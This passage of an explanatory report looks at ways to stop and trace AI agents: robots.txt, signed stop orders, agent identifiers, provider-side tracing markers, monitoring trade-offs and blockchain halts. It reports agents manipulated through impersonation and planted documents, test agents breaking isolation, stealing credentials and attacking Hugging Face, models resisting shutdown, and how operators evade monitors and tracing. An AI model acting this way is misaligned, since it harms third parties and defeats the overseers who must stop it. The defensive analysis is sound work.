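The confusion with BrowserBase might explain the number of disguised requests, but it doesn't explain how Perplexity could answer questions about the test sites. Perplexity's first argument explains that better, since Cloudflare's staff had asked about those sites. That argument would justify fetching the pages, but not pretending to be a different program, if Perplexity did that. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling bots, so it too had a commercial interest in the dispute.

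There is a reasonable case for exempting assistants from robots.txt. A person who opens a page in a browser doesn't check the file first, and an assistant that opens the same page puts about the same load on the server. If assistants had to obey the file, websites could decide which software people use to read them.

On the other hand, an assistant can open dozens of pages to answer one question, and the person who asked may never see the site or its advertisements. Cloudflare treats an advertisement as a sign that the site's owner wanted a human visitor. *RFC 9309* doesn't make clear whether it covers assistants. It describes crawlers as "automated clients", which would include an assistant, but its example is a search engine that follows links from page to page.

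An exemption for any agent sent by a person would be too broad for agents that do more than read. Nearly every OpenClaw agent acts for somebody, so the exemption would cover almost all of them. An agent can also run on a schedule while its owner is asleep and post on a site the owner has never heard of. A narrower exemption could cover fetching a page that someone has just asked to see, but not what the agent later does by itself. But the website can't distinguish the two from the request alone, so it would have to trust the operator.

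### Can a better file solve the problem?

Several groups are working on more precise signals. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on AI preferences, whose drafts would let website owners state, in robots.txt or alongside each page, whether others may use their content to train AI. The group missed its August 2025 target for finishing, partly because its members struggled to agree on how to define the different uses of content. Its work does not cover enforcement.

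PPC Land reports that Cloudflare has added its own signal to robots.txt. A site can use it to ask bots to store nothing ("immediate"), ask them to quote briefly and link back ("reference"), or let them summarise and reproduce its pages ("full"). A proposed file, agent-permissions.json, lists which actions an agent may take on a website.

New files help only if agents read them. Many websites have published llms.txt, a file that points AI systems to useful pages, but 97% of these files received no requests from AI systems, according to an analysis that PPC Land cites.

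These files express standing preferences about one website and cannot be used to tell agents everywhere to stop spreading a malicious instruction, so they are not emergency stops either. Di Maio's proposed emergency signal is closer to one, because it would make agents ask their owners before every outgoing action. It would also be much more dangerous if a stranger could send it.

### Why a stop signal needs authentication

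A crawler fetches robots.txt directly from a website and applies it only to that site, so a stranger would usually have to break into the site to keep crawlers away. A stop order that arrives as a message lacks this protection.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) documents the case Perez cites, in which an agent deleted its files and gave up its administrative privileges to a stranger using its owner's display name. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make OpenClaw agents misbehave through email and Discord, a chat service. One researcher copied the display name of an agent's owner. In their existing channel, the agent, called Ash, checked the account's permanent ID, which had not changed, and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the name as proof of identity.

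It is less clear whether Ash also shut itself down. Shapira and colleagues report that it complied with the order, but the exchange they reproduce shows it only beginning to prepare to shut down.

Storing the owner's permanent ID in Ash's instructions would have defeated this trick on Discord. Other services may not have reliable IDs, so a digital signature is a more general solution:

1. The owner keeps a private key and gives the agent's harness the matching public key.
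2. To stop the agent, the owner signs a message that contains the agent's name, the order, the time and a serial number.
3. The harness checks the signature, and rejects the message if it is too old or the serial number has appeared before. Otherwise, someone could record a genuine stop order and send it again a month later.
4. The harness then ends the agent's operation.

The harness should carry out the last step because some models have resisted shutdown in tests, as Perez notes, and even a cooperative model may fail to stop. In another of the team's tests, a researcher pressured Ash into agreeing to leave the chat server. Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever someone new spoke to it because it had no way to mute incoming messages.

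Signatures on stop orders don't help if an agent also takes instructions from a document that strangers can edit. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and keep a link to it in its memory. The researcher, who could still edit the document, added a holiday called "Agents' Security Test Day", on which Ash was supposed to make other agents shut down. When reminded of the holiday, Ash sent another agent a manipulative email to try to make it shut down. Ash also gave the link to a third agent without being asked, so false stop orders could spread between agents much as other malicious instructions do.

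A valid signature proves only who sent an order, not that they have the right to give it. It would make sense to limit each sender's authority to what they control. Anyone could tell an agent to stop contacting them, a website's owner could tell it to leave the site, and only the operator could shut it down. If a stranger reported an emergency, the agent could pause its riskiest actions until the operator replied.

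### What can a request achieve?

Voluntary stop signals work best when the harm is accidental. An operator whose faulty agent is flooding a small website usually gains nothing from the flood and would gladly stop it, but a spammer would not.

Suppose a website receives 100 abusive requests a minute, 60 from faulty agents and 40 from hostile ones. It publishes a clear stop signal, and the operators responsible for 54 of the 60 accidental requests comply. Of the 46 requests that remain, 40 are hostile, so the hostile share has risen from 40% to 87%. The signal has stopped just over half the abuse, and the website can now block the rest with much less risk of blocking someone who would have cooperated.

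A website owner can also detect bots that ignore robots.txt by listing a page there as off limits to everyone and linking to it nowhere else. A bot that visits the page has probably read the file and disregarded it. The bot may be using a false name, so the owner still has to check its IP address against the ranges that companies such as OpenAI publish, or rely on signed identification.

This evidence is most useful if someone acts on it. Cloudflare says bots that abuse its signals will lose their "Verified" status, and websites can let a bot in by category only if it has this status. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, and the company calls the loss of trusted status across them "a deterrent with teeth", according to PPC Land. Compliance is then hardly voluntary for a bot that needs those websites, and Cloudflare decides which bots have broken the rules.

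## Can an agent be traced to an operator who can stop it?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that AI agents had broken into its systems the previous weekend. It had locked them out but didn't know whose they were. Four days later OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. They came from the July security test in which supposedly isolated agents had found a way to communicate.

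### Locking an agent out without knowing its owner

The agents got in with a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers run their commands, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. To reconstruct the attack, they had a language model analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The commercial models they tried first were useless for this because the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they ran GLM-5.2, a freely available model, on their own machines. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it didn't know which model had powered the attack.

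According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered its role in the attack on Hugging Face indirectly. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring software flagged odd activity on its research systems, and staff traced this to the security test, which they began shutting down. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned of its role by asking Hugging Face to revoke credentials that no longer worked.

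Hugging Face could keep the agents out of its own systems (local defence) without outside help. Finding out who was responsible (attribution) required both companies, because each held part of the evidence. Only OpenAI could stop the agents at their source.

Local defence did not stop the agents from acting elsewhere. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's tests gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's machines. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of experimental models behind most of the attack, but on 29 July it had to shut down another version it had missed.

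Part of the attack may have stopped for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face's defences. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. The investigators didn't know why so many ended then.

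Faster attribution might not have led to a faster stop either. On 27 June OpenAI's staff traced suspicious network scanning to the same kind of test and decided the test could continue. On 5 July they discovered that agents had taken over the shared software store. They repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, a day before agents got onto the internet again. OpenAI knew whose agents these were but underestimated the danger. A complaint from a company whose systems the agents had broken into would probably have been harder to dismiss than an internal alert.

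### What an identifier has to connect

Chan and colleagues divide the problem of identifying agents into three parts. Identity binding confirms who a person or company is and links them to an agent or its actions. Certification supports claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. An agent ID is a unique identifier that can carry both kinds of information. Each ID is assigned to an agent instance, a copy of the agent with its own user, history and memory, because two copies of the same agent can behave very differently.

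Someone trying to stop an agent could use four links.

| The identifier leads to | What a victim could then do |
|---|---|
| The agent instance | Block or report that agent without affecting others that use the same model |
| The operator | Ask the person who can shut the agent down |
| The model provider | Ask it to refuse the agent's requests if the operator doesn't respond |
| The agent's permissions | See whether the agent exceeded them, and ask whoever granted them to withdraw them |

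Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could keep the operator's name private and reveal it when necessary, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

Someone also has to check the claims, and a careless checker can do harm. TRUSTe, later called TrustARC, sold privacy certificates to websites but often didn't carry out the checks it advertised. Chan and colleagues cite research finding that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, presumably because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from being certified.

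Services also need to know when an issuer has withdrawn an identifier. They can ask the issuer each time, download a list of withdrawn identifiers, or accept only identifiers that expire quickly. Asking each time enforces a withdrawal fastest, but it lets the issuer see which services the agent uses and, as with leases, makes the agent depend on the issuer staying online.

### A signed request, step by step

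Web Bot Auth is a method for signing the requests that automated programs send to websites. Suppose a travel company has an agent that compares hotel prices:

1. The company creates a private key and a matching public key. It publishes the public key in a file on its own website, called a key directory, and registers the agent with Cloudflare.
2. The agent's harness adds three headers, which are lines of information about a request. One gives the address of the key directory. Another lists what the signature covers, which key made it and when it expires. The last contains the signature.
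3. When the request reaches a hotel website that uses Cloudflare, Cloudflare first checks these details. This includes a check against attackers who resend a request they have captured.
4. Cloudflare then uses the public key to check the signature.
5. If the signature is valid, Cloudflare treats it as proof of identity and applies the rules for that agent. If any check fails, Cloudflare falls back on its usual methods of detecting bots.

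A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key sent the request. It may not prove what they asked for. In Cloudflare's example, the signature covers only the website's name and the address of the key directory. The signature may not identify the operator either. If an AI company signs requests for a million customers with the same key, the website learns only the company's name, and the company has to work out which customer was responsible.

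IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), a draft, would add a description of the agent to the key directory, including its purpose and how many requests to expect. A hotel could then notice if an agent far exceeded its stated rate. But the description would consist of the operator's own claims.

The travel company can revoke a stolen key by removing it from the directory. Cloudflare's sample directory lets others keep a copy for a day, so a service that read the directory at noon might accept the stolen key until noon the next day. The sample request expires after an hour, but a thief with the key can sign new ones. The hotel can't revoke the key and can only refuse requests signed with it.

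Web Bot Auth is already in use, although it is not yet a standard. The current version, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* by Meunier of Cloudflare and Major of Google (2026), has been an IETF working-group draft since 1 September. Shopify lets merchants admit crawlers that sign their requests, according to *Web Bot Auth*, in the documentation for the website-auditing tool squirrelscan. Fingerprint registers agents separately from Cloudflare, and Kernel, a browser automation platform, can sign the requests its customers' agents send. So far, operators mostly sign requests to get welcome bots past filters, and an operator planning an attack has no reason to sign.

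### Blockchain registries and delegated credentials

ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025, lets people register agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Each agent gets a numbered entry that points to a file describing the agent and how to contact it. The entry is a token that its owner can transfer. Other users can leave public feedback about the agent.

The registry doesn't depend on one company, but it doesn't require anyone to check who the owner is. Nobody can remove someone else's agent, even for abuse. An owner with bad feedback can register again under a new number, and a fraudster can buy an entry with good feedback.

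Delegated credentials record what a person has allowed an agent to do on their behalf. The most familiar kind is the OAuth login token. If someone lets an agent read their calendar, the calendar service can issue a token for that purpose, trace any misuse to the person's account and cancel the token. Chan and colleagues note that these tokens are specific to one service. They can't link what an agent does on the calendar to what it does elsewhere, or link helper agents to the agent that created them.

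| | Web Bot Auth | ERC-8004 | OAuth token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it proves | The sender has a key published at a certain web address | A certain blockchain account owns the entry | An account holder gave the agent certain permissions |
| Who can withdraw it | The key's owner | Nobody but the owner | The account holder or the service |
| What a victim can do | Refuse the key, or contact whoever runs the web address | Leave bad feedback | Usually nothing, unless the victim is the service |

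An OpenClaw agent might have a token for its owner's email account, an Ethereum entry through which other agents find it, and a signing key for websites. If no one links the three, revoking one does not alert the people and systems that rely on the other two.

### Tracing an agent that carries no identifier

Registration is no help with an agent whose operator never registered it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose tracing it through its model provider. The victim sees what the agent does but not which company runs its model. The provider sees every request to the model and the account that pays for it, but not what the agent does with the answers. The proposal connects the two with a marker that the agent unwittingly carries from one to the other:

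1. A victim reports the agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
2. That body puts a unique code where the agent will read it, for example an invented returns number in a customer-service message, and notes the time.
3. It asks each participating model provider to search its records from around that time for the code.
4. A provider that finds the code knows which account to investigate. It can warn the account's owner, suspend the account or pass the result back to the authorised body.

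The method works without the operator's cooperation, and the provider never has to show anyone its other customers' conversations. In the researchers' tests, searches found every code they had put in a conversation.

A malicious operator could defeat the codes by rewording everything before it reaches the model. Chocron and colleagues therefore also tested markers made of ordinary traits, such as a writing habit in a conversation or the layout and purpose of a web page. In the conversation test, the researchers secretly chose five of 30 possible traits, which allows 142,506 combinations. A conversation matched if software detected at least three of the five. An operator who knew all 30 traits but not which five were chosen would have to suppress 28 to be certain of avoiding a match.

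The researchers measured how often they could still find marked sessions when the operator took countermeasures.

| | No countermeasures | Operator rewords everything | Operator rewrites every known trait | Unmarked sessions that matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

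An operator who knows the traits can therefore escape detection in about four conversations out of five. With nine traits instead of five, the researchers still found 84.7% of the conversations after rewriting. Rewriting also damaged the messages, which became more than twice as long and lost 28% of the names they contained. In hacking exercises marked with six traits, it cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%.

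If a provider has 100,000 conversations under way during the search, a 1.5% error rate produces about 1,500 false matches and at most one correct one. The authorised body could repeat the test with newly chosen traits. After three rounds, the expected number of innocent conversations that match every time would be about 0.3 (100,000 × 0.015³), and the right one would have about a 90% chance of doing so. This assumes that the errors are independent and that the agent keeps talking.

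The test conditions were artificial; for example, a language model wrote the conversations. The error rate for hacking exercises is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect.

Hugging Face might have benefited from this method by planting a code in a file the agents were likely to read and having an authorised body send the code to the large model providers. But the agents were part of an internal OpenAI test, so OpenAI would have found the code only if it had searched its own research records as well as its customers' accounts.

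### Where the trail ends

Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose models run on the operator's own hardware, because no provider has records to search. The experimental worm in Toronto ran on captured machines, so even a perfect trace of one copy would have led to a victim rather than the operator.

Stolen credentials also lead investigators to the wrong person. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with each other. They also sent traffic through an unprotected application on Modal, a cloud company, and used a public screenshot service to fetch data. Anyone who traced the attack by its accounts or network addresses would have reached these bystanders first. Revoking the stolen credentials was still right, but it left the agents free to find others.

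New identities are often cheap. Chan and colleagues cite a person who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by creating fake accounts to stream computer-generated music. The price needed to deter abuse depends on how quickly services reject an identity after the abuse begins. If a spammer's agent earns $5 an hour and keeps its identity for 24 hours, a new identity must cost more than $120 to make the spam unprofitable. If services reject the identity within an hour, anything over $5 is enough. Faster revocation would therefore allow lower fees, which matters to honest operators with little money. A service could also extend limits like Moltbook's first-day cap over several weeks, so that a new identity takes time to become fully usable instead of costing money.

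Sometimes investigators know who the operator is but can't make them stop. Chocron and colleagues mention a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group that used Anthropic's Claude Code to attack about thirty targets. Such a group would probably have ignored a court order from a victim's country. But Anthropic could close the group's accounts, so in a case like this, identifying the model provider is more useful than identifying the operator.

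### Refusing agents that won't identify themselves

Defenders of identifiers can answer that services can refuse unidentified agents instead of tracing every agent. An operator who wants to use a bank or a booking site would then have to be traceable, which would give ordinary businesses a strong incentive to identify their agents. Revocation would also be more powerful, because an agent that lost its identifier would lose access to all those services at once.

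This works only if a service can recognise an agent, and an agent without an identifier can pose as a person using a browser. Chan and colleagues also point out that ordinary software has no agent ID, so a service used by both can't reject every program without one. They suggest a separate entrance for agents, with higher request limits to encourage its use. During an outbreak, the service could close that entrance and keep the one for people open. This wouldn't stop agents that use the entrance for people.

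Refusing unidentified agents also reduces privacy. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. If a journalist used an agent to search public records about a powerful company, the agent's identifier could reveal the investigation to that company. If an agent's activity records leaked, attackers could learn which services it used and plant malicious instructions there.

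*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that lets a website recognise welcome agents and limit their requests without linking any request to a particular sender. This would suit the journalist and be enough to stop an agent from flooding a small website. But if the agent did something worse, the website wouldn't know whom to ask to shut it down. A service could therefore let anonymous agents read public pages and reserve riskier actions for agents with a traceable operator.

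Whoever issues the accepted identifiers can also exclude people. Agent Community welcomes the signatures in Web Bot Auth but objects that Cloudflare's version lets the company decide which agents count. An operator can publish a key without anyone's permission, but the key is of little use on a website whose filter recognises only registered agents.

Having several issuers could reduce this dependence, depending on how many of them must vouch for an agent. If services accept an agent when any one of five issuers vouches for it, no single issuer can shut out an honest operator, but an abuser has to fool only the most careless issuer. If services require all five to vouch for an agent, fooling one careless issuer is no longer enough, but any issuer can exclude an operator on its own.

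## What can infrastructure providers see and cut off, and at what cost to privacy?

An agent without an identifier still has to use other companies' machines and services, and each company sees part of what the agent does. Suppose an accountant lets an OpenClaw agent manage her email. An attacker sends a message instructing the agent to upload her clients' tax records to a stranger's server, and the agent does so.

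| Provider | What it sees | What it usually can't see | What it can cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The message, the records, the upload command, its reported result and the paying account | What happens to the records after the upload | The agent's access to its models |
| Cloud company, if the agent runs on a rented machine | The customer, the bill, and how much data goes to which address | The content of encrypted connections | The whole machine |
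| Content delivery network, if the stranger's server uses one | The upload and the address it came from | Activity on websites it doesn't serve | Requests to the websites it serves |
| Email service | The malicious message and the agent's logins | What the agent does with the message | The agent's access to the mailbox |
| Card issuer | Who receives each payment, when and how much | What the agent did with the purchase | Future payments |
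| Internet access provider, if the agent runs at home | The subscriber, and how much data goes to which address | The content of encrypted connections | One address, or the whole household |

Encryption hides content from the companies that carry it, but not from the company at the other end of the connection. The accountant's internet access provider can't read what her agent sends to the model provider, but the model provider can, because it has to decrypt the text before the model can process it.

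### What each provider can do about the agent

The model provider sees the most, because the harness must send it whatever the model needs to choose the next step. The provider can block the upload command before it reaches the harness. However, an operator can split a job between two companies' models, so that one reads the records and the other writes the command, and neither company sees anything alarming. Some attackers also get their models through illegal resellers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, in which case the account is probably in the reseller's name.

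A cloud company could in principle look inside a customer's machine, but customers expect it not to, and some machines encrypt their memory to prevent this. Suspending the machine stops everything the agent does there and anything else the customer runs on it.

A content delivery network, such as Cloudflare's, stands between websites and their visitors. It usually decrypts traffic on a website's behalf, so it can compare requests across many sites. Suppose an agent tries three stolen passwords on each of 5,000 websites. Each site sees only three failed logins, which is not unusual. A network that serves 1,000 of the sites sees 3,000 failed logins and can block the agent at all 1,000 sites, but it can't protect the other 4,000.

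If the agent has its own login, the email service can cancel it without affecting the accountant's. If the agent uses her password, the service may not know which of them opened the message. A card issuer knows much less, but may still notice an agent that suddenly buys 40 gift cards. The issuer can decline the next purchase, but that won't recover the money already spent.

Internet access providers know the least about what an agent is doing. They can often see which websites it contacts, because software commonly sends a site's name unencrypted when it opens a connection. Newer methods hide the name. If the operator uses a virtual private network (VPN), which sends all traffic through another company, the access provider sees only a connection to that company. Disconnecting a household to stop an agent also cuts off everyone else who lives there.

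Traffic patterns can still reveal a problem. On 28 July 2026 the security team at AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a test. The team found that agents had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one hacking challenge, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. AISI was running the test itself, so it could investigate and stop the agents without anyone else's help. An internet access provider that noticed the same transfers from a customer would have found it much harder to tell whether they were harmful.

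### From seeing to stopping

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) provided the original framework for using what infrastructure providers see to oversee agents. It proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs.

Real-time monitoring software checks an agent's inputs and outputs as they pass and flags or blocks anything suspicious. It works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on sending out tax numbers, because it has to act immediately. It can also monitor many agents together, which is useful because one agent that moves money quickly between accounts may be harmless, but thousands doing so at once could overload a bank. Monitoring doesn't require anyone to keep records. Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message without storing everybody's conversations.

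Investigators can use activity logs after an incident to work out what happened and whose choices led to it. The model provider's log is more useful for understanding how the agent came to act, and a service's log for understanding what the action did.

Both measures are simplest when a company runs the agent or its model. For operators who run everything themselves, Chan and colleagues turn to two other groups:

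- Cloud companies could look for large deployments of agents and ask the customer to prove that safeguards such as identifiers are in place.
- Tool and service providers could refuse agents that lack those safeguards.

An operator can avoid the first check by splitting an order. Renting 1,000 GPUs for 10,000 agents from one company would attract attention, but renting ten from each of 100 companies might not. The second check fails if an agent can use a website the way a person does.

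Parts of this framework now exist. Websites can check the signatures that Web Bot Auth adds to requests, and CrowdStrike sells companies a gateway that can block their own agents' access to models. OpenAI monitors its own research systems, although that didn't prevent the attack on Hugging Face. Cloud companies seem to have made less progress. They have no common standard for checking a customer's agents.

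One assumption behind the framework has also weakened. In 2024, Chan and colleagues expected that companies serving models would see a substantial share of agent activity, partly because the most capable models were available only through them. Operators can now download models good enough for serious work, such as the one Hugging Face used to analyse the attack on its systems.

### The NCSC's advice on cutting agents off

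On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice for organisations that build or run agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends that they be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by restricting both its network access and its communication with the infrastructure that runs its model.

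The NCSC advises an organisation to run its agent in a sandbox, a closed environment that controls what the agent can reach, and to block every connection that the task doesn't need. The organisation should also separate the agent from the service that runs its model where possible, so that staff can cut the link between them. It should name a person responsible for the agent and monitor the agent's riskier activity in real time.

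*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) lists the NCSC's four levels of network access. The level affects what staff would have to cut in an emergency.

| Level | What the agent can reach | What staff would have to cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet | All outside connections, including the one to the model |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations | The same, but with fewer destinations to check afterwards |
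| 3 | Only the service that runs its model | One link |
| 4 | Nothing outside, because the model runs inside the sandbox | No outside link exists, so staff must halt the agent on the machine |

Level 2 would have stopped the accountant's agent from contacting the stranger's server. Heaton points out that making the agent read-only would not have stopped it, because an agent can leak private data by putting it in the address of a web page it visits. Even an approved list has gaps, because the agent could leave the records on an approved website where strangers can read them. The agents in OpenAI's July test communicated through a software store they had permission to read.

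DIGIT reports that, for especially risky work, the NCSC recommends an isolated, disconnected environment with the necessary tools and information downloaded in advance. This protects outsiders well if the isolation holds, but it also prevents outside providers from seeing what the agent is doing or interrupting it.

The NCSC also tells organisations to make their agents' traffic easy for others to recognise, according to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*. An outsider who notices a problem can then contact someone who can stop it. Like other voluntary identifiers, this does little against a hostile operator.

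### Ten thousand false alarms a day

A provider that monitors all its users faces a problem of scale. Suppose it handles 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 100 are harmful. Its detector catches 99% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary ones.

- True alarms: 100 × 0.99 = 99
- False alarms: 9,999,900 × 0.001 = about 10,000

Fewer than 1% of the flagged sessions are harmful, even though the detector is very accurate. If a person takes five minutes to check each one, the provider needs about 105 reviewers working eight-hour days. If the provider instead suspends every flagged account automatically, it wrongly suspends about 10,000 accounts a day.

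The errors also add up for each user. If errors were independent, someone with one ordinary session a day would have about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.999^365). In practice, some people, including security investigators like those at Hugging Face, would have many more false alarms than others.

A second check can reduce the number of false alarms. If it catches 95% of the harmful sessions that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary ones, about 94 true alarms and 100 false ones remain. Two people could review them in a day, but the second check would miss five harmful sessions that the first one caught. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If the same technical vocabulary triggers false alarms in both, most of the false alarms will remain.

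The right response also depends on how common harmful sessions are. If a malicious instruction spreads until 100,000 of the 10 million sessions are harmful, the first detector produces 99,000 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms are correct. Automatic suspension, though reckless on an ordinary day, might therefore be reasonable during an outbreak if the provider has independent evidence of the outbreak.

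Chan and colleagues suggest a milder response to some alarms: pausing the activity until the user approves it. A false alarm would then briefly interrupt the user's work instead of making them lose their account. This would probably have saved the accountant's records, but it wouldn't stop a malicious operator, who would approve the theft.

### Why an agent's log describes its user's life

Suppose an agent manages a man's email, calendar and shopping. Its log for one day might include a question about a lump on his neck, an appointment with a cancer specialist, a search of his insurance policy, and a message to his sister asking her not to tell his employer. Without the agent, several companies would each have held part of this information, but the log holds all of it, in order. It also contains information about his sister, who never agreed to use an agent.

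Chan and colleagues warn that as agents take over more of what people do, information about the agents becomes almost the same as information about their users. Deleting the man's name may not help much, because his appointments and his sister's email address could still identify him. Several methods can reduce this exposure, but each also makes the log less useful.

Aggregation replaces individual records with totals. A provider might report that the share of agents sending files to new addresses rose from 4% to 9% overnight. This could reveal an outbreak without exposing the man's illness, but it wouldn't show which agents to stop. Adding random noise to the totals protects individuals better but makes a single harmful agent harder to notice.

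Deleting logs quickly limits what a thief or a government can obtain later. By 2024 some cloud providers offered business customers language models with no logging, although Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. But investigators often need older records. OpenAI discovered its role in the Hugging Face attack more than a week after the break-in. If every relevant log had been deleted after 72 hours, much of the evidence would have been gone by then. Some harms take even longer to appear, such as Chan and colleagues' example of a hiring agent whose bias becomes visible only when someone examines its decisions over a long period.

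Providers could also keep identifiable logs but release them only after approving a request. An investigator would have to show a compelling need, and an independent adjudicator could decide. This prevents casual browsing, but approval takes time. If a malicious instruction triples its reach every 30 minutes, it can grow more than 6,000-fold during a four-hour wait, as long as there are enough agents left to compromise. The provider should therefore be able to act on its own alarm immediately, and only outsiders who want to read the records should need approval.

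Under independent custody, a separate body, such as a data trust, holds the logs, and its representatives decide on the users' behalf who may see them. This makes it harder for a model provider to use the logs for its own purposes. But the provider still sees the data while serving the model, and the new body needs money and good security. Investigators may also have to deal with several such bodies to follow one agent across services.

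### Is the monitoring worth it?

A model provider can read a harmful command before the harness runs it, while a victim often learns of an attack after it has succeeded. After the summer's incidents, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called for real-time oversight and said that detecting incidents afterwards would not be enough on its own.

Monitoring can also make stops more selective. A provider that knows nothing about individual agents can only cut off all of them or none, so refusing to monitor could expose ordinary users to a much broader shutdown in an emergency. Monitoring can even protect privacy. The accountant's clients would presumably rather have software inspect one upload command than have a thief obtain their tax records.

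The case against it is that the same system makes surveillance far easier. Watching what people do used to require gathering information from many places, but an agent sends much of it through one company. A few cloud companies rent out most of the world's computing power, so Chan and colleagues argue that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. A filter that blocks stolen tax records today could block political leaflets after an update that no user notices. Stored logs could also leak if the provider's security is poor.

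People with the most to hide have the strongest reason to move from monitored commercial models to local ones. Suppose monitoring catches 90% of harmful agents that use commercial models, but half of all harmful agents move to local ones. The share of harmful agents caught falls to 45%, while every honest customer who stays is still monitored. If important services then refuse agents from unmonitored providers, users may have to accept invasive logging, or an agent that works badly in their language, to do ordinary business.

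These objections are very hard to answer when a provider keeps detailed, identifiable logs of everyone for months. They have less force against a check that covers only a few dangerous actions, such as large payments and bulk uploads, and stores data only when it raises an alarm. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest prioritizing high-risk tools, such as scientific platforms that handle dangerous chemicals, and business use over personal use. A narrow check would miss some harm, but it would leave much less data for a government or a thief to take.

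### What local models leave invisible

If an operator runs a local model on their own computer, no model provider receives the agent's instructions and no cloud company can suspend the machine. Outsiders can't tell from a distance how many agents it runs, what the agents remember or what they will do next. An agent that damages files on that computer may leave no evidence anywhere else.

A model's attacks on other people are still partly visible. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported that the intelligence firm Infrawatch had tracked attack frameworks on 8,105 internet hosts. These frameworks coordinate groups of agents to look for weaknesses, often using open models. The NCSC advised potential victims to log activity thoroughly, limit requests and new accounts, and plant fake credentials where no legitimate user would look. Services can use these defences without knowing where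 the model runs, but each defence protects only the service that adopts it.

Infrastructure providers may see no sign of an attack before it starts. Two local agents could plan a theft over an encrypted connection between private homes, and their internet access providers would see only that two subscribers had exchanged some data.

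## How have blockchains without an owner been halted?

No single infrastructure provider can stop a whole network of agents. Blockchains are also designed so that no single party can stop them, but the people who run them have halted several in emergencies, sometimes within hours.

A blockchain is a record of transactions kept in identical copies on many independent computers. The record grows in batches called blocks. Anyone can submit a transaction, but it counts only if the network accepts a block that contains it. Computers called validators help decide which blocks the network accepts.

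### How a chain stops or changes course

Bitcoin's validators are called miners. They compete to add blocks by doing calculations that take a lot of computing power, and everyone follows the chain with the most calculation behind it. On many newer chains, validators deposit tokens, known as stake, and vote on blocks in proportion to their stake. Berachain and Cosmos Hub work this way, and a block there needs approval from validators holding more than two thirds of the stake.

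In a chain of this kind with 30 equal validators, each block needs 21 votes. If ten operators switch off their machines, the other 20 can't approve anything, so the chain stops for everybody. Restarting it takes 21 operators, so it is easier to stop the chain than to restart it.

Validators can also install software with different rules about which transactions are valid, which is called a fork. A soft fork only forbids things that the old rules allowed, so computers running the old software can still follow the new chain. A hard fork allows something the old rules forbade, so computers running the old software reject the new blocks. If some validators keep using the old software, the chain splits in two.

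| Intervention | Who can do it | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Halting the chain | Enough validators to prevent agreement | Other chains, including any the thief has already reached |
| Blocking addresses | Enough validators to reject the thief's transactions | Everyone else's transactions |
| Reversing history | Enough validators to make a changed record prevail | The chain, with some transactions discarded or money reassigned |
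| Pausing one application | Whoever holds its pause key, if it has one | The chain and its other applications |

### Rewriting the record

On 15 August 2010 someone used a bug in Bitcoin to create 184 billion bitcoins, about 9,000 times the intended maximum. The software added up two payments whose total was too large for the space available, so the total came out negative and the transaction passed the check. According to Bitcoin Institute's *Value overflow incident* (2010), the developer Jeff Garzik noticed about an hour later and posted about it on a public forum. Bitcoin's pseudonymous creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, warned users by email not to trust later transactions, and released corrected software within about five hours of the discovery.

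Nobody could force miners to install the upgrade. In a message reproduced in Share Talk's *Bitcoin History Part 10*, Nakamoto explained that the good chain would overtake the bad one once miners with more than half the network's computing power had upgraded.

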